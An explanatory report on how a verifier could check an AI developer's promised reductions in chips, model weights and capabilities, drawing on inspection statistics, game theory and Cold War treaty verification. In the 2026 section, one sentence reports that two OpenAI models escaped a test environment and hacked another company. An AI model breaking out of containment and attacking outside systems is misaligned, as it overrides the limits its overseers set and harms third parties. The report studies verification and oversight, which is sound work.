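# Verifying promised reductions in AI compute, models or capabilities when the developer controls the evidence

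## What a promised reduction is and why its records are hard to trust

An AI developer, or a government that speaks for one, can promise to run fewer computers, give up a model, or make its systems less capable. A promised reduction from a stated starting level to a stated lower level is a drawdown. States have made such promises about weapons for decades and have let inspectors check them. Checking an AI drawdown is difficult because the developer's own staff count the chips, keep the logs of what each chip did, and control the storage that holds the models.

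Suppose a large AI developer declares that it has 500,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Analysts use this unit because developers run several makes and generations of chip. The developer promises to switch off 200,000 H100-equivalents, delete its newest model, and run nothing above a named capability level, such as a fixed score on a set of hacking tasks. The 200,000 H100-equivalents fill 5,000 racks (the tall cabinets that hold machines in a data center), at 40 to a rack. If the developer keeps its word, 300,000 H100-equivalents stay on.

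AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and developers use them mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips process text and other data for months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it gives good answers. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy of them has, for most purposes, the model. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Nvidia's data-center chips can do both jobs. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a proposal to stop making such chips for a time and to make ones that are practical only for inference. Until something like that happens, the fact that chips are running doesn't show which job they are doing.

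### Chips, weights and capabilities

Chips are the easiest to check of the three things the developer has promised to cut. They take up floor space, draw power and have serial numbers, and an inspector can walk past 5,000 racks and see whether the lights are on. For roughly this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their whole scheme on accounting for chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Electricity has too many other uses to track well, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. They also warn that inspectors can find a data center and still know little about what goes on inside it.

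A model's weights are files that can be copied. If an engineer erases the newest model while a verifier watches, the verifier learns only that one copy is gone. The erasure doesn't show whether another copy remains on a backup drive or with a partner company.

Someone has to test a model to learn its capabilities, because inspecting chips or weights doesn't reveal them, and the result depends on the test. Baker and colleagues call existing evaluations limited and point out that a rule such as "scores below Y on a benchmark" may fail to capture the harm its drafters had in mind. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* and argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI at all.

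The capability promise is also the broadest of the three, since "run nothing" covers even a single server. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips over several months. A small deployment could use less power than a meter's margin of error, and so few people need to know about it that a whistleblower may never come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring inside the chips, or on the cables between them, might catch small deployments too. They also concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

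### What a verifier has to establish

The developer's statement that it holds 500,000 H100-equivalents is a declaration, the inspected party's own account of what it holds, used or destroyed. The figure is also the baseline, the starting quantity from which everyone will measure the cut. The verifier, who judges whether the developer kept its promise, needs to check the declaration's correctness (whether the items in it are as described) and its completeness (whether it leaves anything out). Correctness is easier to check, because the verifier can pick some racks from the developer's list and open them. To check completeness, the verifier has to search for undeclared items or estimate how much there should be from evidence such as purchases and power bills.

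The pair of terms comes from nuclear safeguards, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meant to detect any diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), inspectors in a country that has accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities try to detect the removal of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

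Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. Their verifier has to confirm that chips were used as declared and that those uses follow the rules. It must also confirm that known data centers aren't doing undeclared work, and that no large data center or scattered collection of chips is missing from the declaration. In the example, a verifier who has inspected all 5,000 racks and found them dark has done much of the work of checking correctness for one promise but has barely started on completeness.

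The IAEA accepts that it can't offer absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead. Baker and colleagues allow that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence. Neither standard establishes how sure a verifier of AI reductions needs to be, because people disagree about how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

### Five ways a drawdown can be false

The developer can begin by inflating its baseline. Suppose it declares 500,000 H100-equivalents, but only 420,000 work and the other 80,000 are failed boards and chips still on order. It then "switches off" those 80,000 along with 120,000 working ones, which leaves the 300,000 it promised. A verifier who counts only at the end finds nothing wrong. The real cut was 120,000, but that will be hard to show later unless somebody counted working chips at the start. The inflated baseline makes no difference to someone who worries only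 about the 300,000 still running, but it does to a rival that switched off 200,000 working chips in exchange, because the developer gave up only 120,000.

A developer can also do the opposite and leave stock out of its declaration. Suppose it has 560,000 H100-equivalents but declares only 500,000, omitting 60,000 in a leased hall abroad under a subsidiary's name. Every rack it lists is accurately declared, and it switches off all 200,000 that it said it would. It then has 360,000 running instead of 300,000.

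The disposal might also never happen. Staff could switch the racks off for the visit and turn 1,000 of them back on that night, which would restore 40,000 H100-equivalents. Faking the model's deletion is even easier, since an engineer can erase the weights from the main storage and keep the backup.

Relabelling is harder to catch because the developer doesn't need to physically hide anything. It could sell 50,000 of the promised 200,000 H100-equivalents to a friendly company and rent them back, which would take them off its books while it kept using them. It could also leave the chips where they are and log its researchers' experiments as customer traffic. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes two subtler versions. In one, a model that the company offers to outside customers does AI research, and the results return to the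 company. In the other, the company does its research with another company's publicly available model, so even a perfect audit of its own chips would not reveal it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The IAEA gives the example of a state that puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make undeclared plutonium.

With regrowth, unlike all of these, every declaration can be true on the day the developer makes it, so a one-off count at the end of a drawdown can't guard against it. Say the deleted model took 250,000 H100-equivalents 120 days to train. The developer still has the data, the code and the know-how, so the 300,000 still running could train it again in 100 days, or in 50 if its engineers have made the training code twice as efficient by then. Baker and colleagues expect violations to get easier over time as factories turn out more and faster chips and researchers find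 more efficient algorithms, and they think holding down a specific capability forever probably isn't viable. Lifland adds that a developer that delays its training runs but keeps improving its software builds up an "overhang" of unused progress, which could be released in a burst once training resumes.

Baker and colleagues reason that a set of checks is about as strong as the weakest of them, because a developer that means to cheat needs only one of these routes and would presumably take the one where it is least likely to be caught. The exception they note is that small violations of several kinds can add up. If the developer in the example kept back 10,000 H100-equivalents by each of five methods, each gap might pass for a counting error, but together they would amount to a quarter of the promised cut.

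### Who is checking whom

The evidence a verifier can see depends on its relationship to the developer. Three relationships are common, and evidence that would satisfy one verifier may be unavailable to another.

Rival states have to bargain for access. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty that followed later that year didn't cover underground tests. For AI, the same article notes that data centers and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require their owners to hand over logs. But each gain in assurance may also expose information a rival wants.

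That trade-off affects the three promises differently. Baker and colleagues consider a declaration of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a declaration of what the chips did, because a declaration of what they did would contain weights and algorithms. A rival state can therefore hope to get a count of the 200,000 H100-equivalents, plus whatever its own intelligence services find. It will have a harder time getting access to the logs, and it probably won't get access to the weights except through an arrangement that lets it test them without reading them. If it finds a violation, it still has to work out whether the company acted alone or with its government's backing.

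A regulator could in principle have the best access of anyone, with the right to demand purchase records, question staff and punish false answers, but its access in practice depends on the statute. US officials have already shown that they can hold up a product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reported that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited-access tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had prompted the action against Anthropic. Both cases concern release, and stopping a release takes far less access than confirming that a company has stopped using something internally. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list greater government and public visibility into automated AI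 research first, which suggests that officials don't have much of it yet.

The public has the least evidence to work with. It has only the company's statements, press reports, the occasional whistleblower and the products themselves. Baker and colleagues explain that testing the products can't reveal a model the company uses only in-house, that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and serve them something tamer, and that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to how the company trained it. Members of the public mostly have to rely on outside evaluators whom the company lets in, and even an honest evaluator may see only what the company chooses to show. ChinaTalk's discussion of who gets that access came with the phrase "METR's monopoly on trust", which refers to a non-profit that tests AI models.

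### Why the question became practical in 2026

Baker and colleagues found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verifying rules on frontier AI. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international cooperation on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland defines pacing as intervening to delay the arrival of AI with a given capability. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest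 AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, the week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They agreed on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Verification still matters to the letter's argument because a company that fears losing ground will want to see its competitors slow down too. Some developers have since announced pauses of their own.

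Engineers have started building verification tools. The hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips that checks recorded work by re-running it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI to write his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that such tools aren't ready to deploy. He expects that if governments agreed on a training pause now, they would have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to reopen.

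## What theory says about inspecting a party that writes its own records

A verifier with a list of 5,000 racks can open a random sample and calculate the chance that it missed a running one. The calculation is valid for the racks on the list, but the developer wrote the list, and the calculation doesn't cover any racks the developer left off.

### Checking a sample of the racks

Suppose the developer from the example declares all 5,000 racks off but leaves 50 of them running. The verifier picks 300 racks at random and opens them. The first one is dark with a probability of 4,950/5,000, or 99%. If it is dark, then 4,949 of the remaining 4,999 are dark too, so the second is dark with a probability of 4,949/4,999. The verifier misses the cheating only if it opens 300 dark racks in a row:

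P(miss) = 4,950/5,000 × 4,949/4,999 × … × 4,651/4,701 ≈ 4.5%

So it finds at least one running rack about 95% of the time. Assuming that every pick has a 99% chance of being a dark rack gives nearly the same answer, because the chance that all 300 picks are dark is then 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

Under the same shortcut, the share of running racks matters far more than the length of the list. With 500 running racks among 50,000, the verifier would still need to open only about 300. Small violations are much harder to find. If the developer leaves just 5 of its 5,000 racks on, checking 300 gives about a 27% chance of finding one, and the verifier would have to open about 2,250 to raise that chance to 95%.

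All of this assumes that the verifier chooses the racks, that nobody can switch off a chosen rack before the inspector reaches it, and that the inspector always recognises a running rack. If she recognises one only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

If the developer moves the 50 running racks to a leased hall that it never declared, every rack on the list really is switched off. The fractions become 5,000/5,000, then 4,999/4,999, and so on, all equal to 1. The probability of a miss is therefore 100%, whether the verifier opens 300 racks or all 5,000. The same limit applies to methods that re-run a random sample of a developer's recorded jobs, because an unrecorded job can't come up in the sample.

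Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that the IAEA's older inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspecting a larger sample of the declared facilities wouldn't have helped. To find secret sites, the agency now relies on tips from national intelligence services and its own limited information, and many states have given it broader rights to investigate suspicious places.

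### Balancing the books

A verifier can also check whether the developer's figures add up. In a material balance, it takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts disposals, and compares the result with the stock it finds. Suppose the developer starts the year with 500,000 chips (all H100s, for simplicity), receives 30,000 and scraps 50,000. The verifier expects to find 480,000 chips, running or switched off. It finds 474,000, so 6,000 are missing.

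A gap could be due to theft, concealment or bad bookkeeping. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, but some are in transit, some have failed without being removed from the records, and a mixed stock has to be converted into H100-equivalents. A 1% uncertainty in a stock of 500,000 is 5,000 chips, or 125 full racks, so a gap of 6,000 would be only slightly larger than ordinary error.

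The verifier therefore has to decide how big a gap should trigger an alarm. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph that grew out of work on nuclear safeguards, treats accusing an honest party and clearing a dishonest one as the two errors of a statistical test. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one increases the other. Suppose the 5,000 is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve. To accuse an honest developer no more than 5% of the time, the verifier should raise the alarm only when more than about 8,200 chips are missing. A developer that hides 5,000 will then set off the alarm about 26% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 5,000 raises the chance of catching that developer to 50%, but an honest developer would then be accused 16% of the time. With the stricter threshold, a developer would have to hide about 16,500 chips for the verifier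 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Nuclear safeguards use numerical values for three such choices. The first is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The second is the detection time, which is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The agency's traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The third is the false alarm rate, which inspectors usually keep to 5% or less.

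An AI agreement would need its own versions, and the significant quantity would be the hardest to set. Training the deleted model in the example took 250,000 chips 120 days, or 30 million chip-days. With 5,000 hidden chips, the developer would need more than 16 years to train it again, so a verifier concerned only about retraining could accept a 1% error. With 60,000 hidden chips, it would need 500 days. These times shrink as training code improves, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly if at all. If the concern is that someone will run a dangerous model that already exists, even 5,000 hidden chips may be far too many.

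The balance has the same weakness as the sample. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, starts from a statistical test and turns it into a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data. If the developer has 60,000 chips in an undeclared hall, the balance still closes, because those chips are missing from both sides of the sum. To find them, the verifier needs a figure from someone else, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

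### Why some cheating remains

A verifier can use statistics to estimate how likely it is to catch a violation, but whether the developer commits one depends on what it stands to gain and lose. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, an early study of this kind of problem, the RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher worked out how an inspector could best use a fixed number of checks on items from an assembly line, or on seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

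A simpler game with invented numbers shows the logic. The developer gains 10 if it cheats and the verifier doesn't inspect, and loses 40 if it is caught. The verifier loses 1 for an inspection, 20 for a violation it misses and 5 for one it catches in time. An inspection always finds a violation if there is one. In each cell, the verifier's result comes first.

| | Developer complies | Developer cheats |
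|---|---|---|
| **Verifier inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −40 |
| **Verifier stays away** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

Neither the verifier nor the developer can settle on one choice. If the verifier always inspects, the developer complies, which makes inspecting a waste of money. The verifier then stops inspecting, the developer cheats, and the verifier starts inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, both choose at random.

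If the verifier inspects with probability p, a developer that cheats can expect 10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p, which is 10 − 50p. Complying gives it 0, so the two options are equal when p is 20%. If the developer cheats with probability q, the verifier can expect −1 − 5q if it inspects and −20q if it doesn't, and those are equal when q is 1/15, or about 7%. If the developer cheated more often, the verifier would inspect every time. Some cheating remains because, if the developer cheated less often, the verifier would do better not to inspect.

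The larger the penalty, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty). With a gain of 10, the threshold is 20% for a penalty of 40 and 5% for a penalty of 190. If there is no penalty, only certain detection can deter cheating. No penalty is large enough if the chance of detection is zero, as it is for the undeclared hall when the verifier checks only the list.

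In this game, a heavier penalty lets the verifier inspect less often but doesn't reduce the 7% chance of cheating, which depends only on the verifier's own costs. To eliminate cheating, the verifier has to commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces that it will inspect 21% of the time, chosen at random, and the developer believes it, cheating loses the developer 0.5 on average and complying is better. The verifier then loses 0.21 on average, compared with 1.33 in the equilibrium without a commitment. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that it also works over many periods, with the inspected party acting legally as long as the inspector has inspections left. The main difficulty is continuing to pay for inspections that find nothing.

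Von Stengel also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best probability of inspecting in any period depends on how many periods and visits remain and how heavy the penalty is, but not on how many violations have already succeeded. The verifier can therefore follow the best schedule without knowing how many violations it has missed.

Many of these models make the simplifying assumption that inspection is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side loses the other gains. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) questions this assumption because both sides want to avoid false alarms. In his foreword to the monograph by Avenhaus and Krieger, the economist Akira Okada distinguishes technical parameters from political ones, which a government has to supply. An inspector who assumes cheating will happen and wants to catch it quickly needs only technical parameters, such as detection probabilities.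 An inspector who wants to deter cheating also needs the political parameters, which are what each side would gain and lose.

### What an inspection gives away

In the game above, an inspection costs the verifier money and does not harm an honest developer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control between states is rare because inspections also let a rival see where to strike and how weak the other side is. Without that risk, a state that meant to comply could simply allow inspections, and arms control ought to be common.

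They model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. The arming state will comply only if the rewards of the deal, weighted by the chance of losing them, outweigh the temptation to cheat. Suppose that each attempt to arm costs 1, has a 10% chance of success, and would be worth 50 if it succeeded. The temptation is then 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 to the arming state. It loses that 10 if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons soon become known, or if the attempt fails but the monitor notices. Leaving aside the model's discounting of future gains, monitoring has to satisfy

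10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × chance of noticing) ≥ 4

which means that the monitor must notice at least a third of the failed attempts. That is the minimum amount of transparency. There is also a maximum, because at some point the monitor learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the maximum in this example were a quarter, no level of inspection would suit both sides. When inspections expose nothing of military value, on the other hand, Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

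Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their model fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard for spies to miss. They failed to limit air and land forces. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military work, so a treaty would have needed inspectors inside it, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had run. The disputes about Iraq's weapons involved the same conflict over access. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the problem caused.

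*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to identify which technologies make the problem worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the physical object, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely, and when a technology is widely used, a close look reveals more information unrelated to the treaty.

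Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies. Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel, but the material has few uses, so states could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Warships are part of a much larger industry but easy to recognise, and states could watch them from outside. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely integrated fall into what they call a "dead zone", where they put drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement they found on any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

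The two papers disagree about why American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had changed. Space rockets and military missiles had once stood on similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s the military ones were going into hardened silos, and in a 1971 estimate US intelligence analysts could tell the two programmes apart by their hardware. Better sensors may be enough for an AI agreement if Coe and Vaynman are right, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, the agreement may need different hardware, such as chips that are practical only for inference.

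### Are AI data centres in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe think AI will become difficult to inspect. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from the outside, and that a state that opened up its algorithms to prove the difference could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments instead regulate how others use AI, which is observable, even though this means responding only after the damage is done.

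Their forecast goes beyond their evidence, because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They also had in mind limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to look inside the software, whereas checking a promise to switch off 200,000 chips would require less access.

Their own criteria make the answer depend on the promise. A data centre resembles a shipyard more than a laboratory when the promise concerns how many racks are on. But an operator can switch the racks from inference to training by loading different software, which is much faster than converting a shipyard. Promises about what the remaining 300,000 chips do are therefore much closer to the dead zone.

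The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case of this harder kind, in which the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

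The article proposes a requirement it calls "filterability". The system should keep the evidence of compliance technically and institutionally separate from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they happen to see. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Coe and Vaynman describe a simple precedent from the 1980s, when the United States devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant that could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do the same for AI computing against a hostile state.

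Optimists believe that technology can provide much of that separation. Satellites and remote sensors let a verifier see more without going inside, and chips could use cryptography to confirm that a run obeyed a rule without disclosing the run. Baker, who later led the RAND working paper on AI agreements, is the most hopeful of the writers here. He found no known major failure in the strongest version of each of the three kinds of nuclear verification: inspections against the spread of weapons, US–Russian arms limits, and test bans, though there could have been violations that nobody detected. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, so he doubts that disclosing data centres would be unbearable. But his optimism depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to inspect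 chips without exposing their users' secrets, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could expand quickly.

Even if the engineering works, verification could help a rival spy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology that improves monitoring may also improve espionage, so it doesn't always make agreement easier. The War on the Rocks article applies this to AI. Cryptography can hide a message's contents but not when it arrives, so a long series of bare "within the limit" messages could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to an analyst who combines them with data on power use, satellite images and hiring. A rival can also store today's messages and examine them later with better AI.

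Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complied. This would solve the problem if both sides trusted the third party, but each may suspect it of bias or fear that the other side's spies have infiltrated it.

### Three inspections or seven

No verification system removes all doubt, so someone has to decide how much to accept. In 1963, negotiators argued over whether a comprehensive nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The number of inspections wasn't the only obstacle to the ban, since the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

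Dresher's game gives an idea of what the four extra visits might have been worth. Divide a year into n periods and give the inspector m visits. The inspected party sees each visit and can cheat at most once. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses b if a visit coincides with the violation. Von Stengel's general solution then gives the cheater's expected gain as

C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

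where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), three visits leave the cheater an expected gain of 165/299, or 0.55. Seven visits cut it to 330/3,302, or 0.10. On those terms, Washington had a good reason to hold out.

But if the penalty is ten times the gain, three visits leave the cheater only 165/3,080, or 0.05, which is less than seven visits did with the lighter penalty. A government can accept three visits if it expects a violation to bring severe consequences. If it expects little response, it will want seven, and even that may not satisfy it. The negotiators weren't solving this equation, and real inspectors had to choose among ambiguous tremors rather than months. Still, the calculation shows that the number of visits depended partly on what each government thought the other would do after a violation,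 so better seismographs alone couldn't have settled it.

Those expectations can change quickly. A book on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) contrasts political progress, which can reverse almost overnight, with technical progress, in which "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved". If the verifier of an AI drawdown decides to open 300 racks while relations are good, its government may want 2,250 opened after a quarrel, even though nothing in the data centre has changed.

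## Treaty reductions in which inspectors counted against an exchanged inventory

The East–West talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions in central Europe opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty. The two sides never got as far as negotiating the number of inspections, because they couldn't agree how many soldiers there were to start with. Negotiators did better with missiles and tanks, but much of the difficulty there also came from the starting inventory.

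### Two counts of the same army

In November 1973, NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had about 925,000 ground troops in central Europe, compared with NATO's 777,000. The Pact released no figure until the summer of 1976, when it claimed 805,000, according to a press report from that December in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. An August briefing by the CIA (1976) put the Pact at 950,000 and NATO at 790,000.

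The West wanted both alliances to reduce their forces to a common ceiling. By the CIA's figures, a ceiling of 700,000 would have required the Pact to send home 250,000 soldiers and NATO 90,000. By the Pact's own figure, it would have had to send home only 105,000, not many more than NATO. Accepting the other side's count therefore also meant accepting its view of how to divide the reductions fairly.

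The Pact had a reason to understate its numbers, but the Western count was uncertain too. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of US diplomatic records, includes a July 1973 memorandum in which two White House aides warned Henry Kissinger that their data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops than the planners had assumed. The higher figure equals the gap between NATO's count of 925,000 and the Pact's count of 805,000.

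Neither alliance had inspectors with a right to count the other's forces. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) recounts that by October 1980 the diplomats had been meeting weekly for seven years. The Pact finally published detailed figures for all its forces in Europe in January 1989. The figures still differed considerably from NATO's, but US officials called them "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. New talks opened that March, and this time the negotiators concentrated on tanks, guns and aircraft.

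### Missiles cut up in front of witnesses

By then the United States and the Soviet Union were already destroying missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, both promised to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A promise to eliminate all missiles is easier to check than a promise to keep fewer, because after the deadline a single such missile in either country's hands would be a violation, however many there had been at the start.

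The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each sent teams to the other's sites to compare the list with what was there. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* calls these visits baseline inspections. Inspectors then watched the destruction. Crews destroyed most missiles either by exploding them unarmed and burning the stages, or by cutting them in half and severing the wings and tails. Once a base had no missiles left, inspectors returned for a close-out inspection to confirm that missile work there had ended.

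Two other checks guarded against missiles that might appear later. Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, according to a US government text reproduced by International Information Programs. Inspectors also continuously monitored what left a factory at Votkinsk in Russia and another at Magna in Utah. All inspections ended on 31 May 2001.

The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to the summary *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, reports that the last SS-20 was eliminated in May 1991. In the first three years, the US inspection agency sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations and 64 to escort Soviet inspectors watching American ones, according to an inspection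 history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the related SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty's limits. The SS-25 travelled by road in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might have an SS-20 inside. The Soviet Union didn't want foreigners opening the canisters of a missile it was entitled to keep. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the treaty instead gave inspectors the right to measure the fast neutrons coming from the canister. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons that pass through the canister wall, and an SS-25 had one warhead where an SS-20 had three, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart from outside. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, built the detectors. According to Sandia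 Lab News, both governments later approved them for other treaties, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

Even with an instrument in place, the two sides argued about its use. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in March 1990 the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors X-ray three missile containers at Votkinsk, and that Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister.

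East Germany had 24 SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned, and no inspection had found them. The Soviet Union had declared in October 1989 that all of its own SS-23s were gone. According to *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by a US congressman, the East German missiles came to light because the East Germans announced that they were destroying some. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also turned out to have them.

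Moscow said it had broken no rule, because it had transferred the missiles before signing and the three countries weren't parties to the treaty. Washington replied that the Soviet negotiators had acted in bad faith, because every SS-23 should have been declared and destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) sets out both positions and reports that some of the missiles were still there seven years later. No international procedure covered them, and their owners got rid of them by national decisions. The last of the allies' missiles of this general kind were eliminated in 2002, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

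The missiles had been transferred to an ally before the inventory was written. The inspectors therefore faced the same problem as in the leased hall example, which involved a subsidiary instead of an ally.

### The tanks that left before the count

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, limited the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. A country had to dispose of the difference between what it declared and what it could keep. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks and could keep 13,150, so it had to dispose of about 7,500, and leaving tanks out of the declaration would have lowered that number.

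Delegates exchanged their inventories in Vienna the day before the signing. They could compare the new Soviet figures with a set from July 1988, and the total for ground equipment had fallen by more than half.

| Soviet ground equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the treaty zone, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 | 141,780 |
| Moved east of the Urals before signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
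| Reassigned to naval, rocket and civil defence forces | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |
| In the zone at signature, as the Soviet Union finally agreed to count it | 21,658 | 31,615 | 15,018 | 68,291 |

Most of the missing equipment had gone east, beyond the treaty's boundary. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), delivered to the Joint Consultative Group, which handled disputes under the treaty, gives the Soviet count of the transfers. Units in the eastern Soviet Union had received 20,800 items, and the rest had gone into storage or were being used for repairs and replacements. If the 16,400 tanks had stayed in Europe, the Soviet Union would have had to dispose of nearly 24,000 tanks rather than about 7,500.

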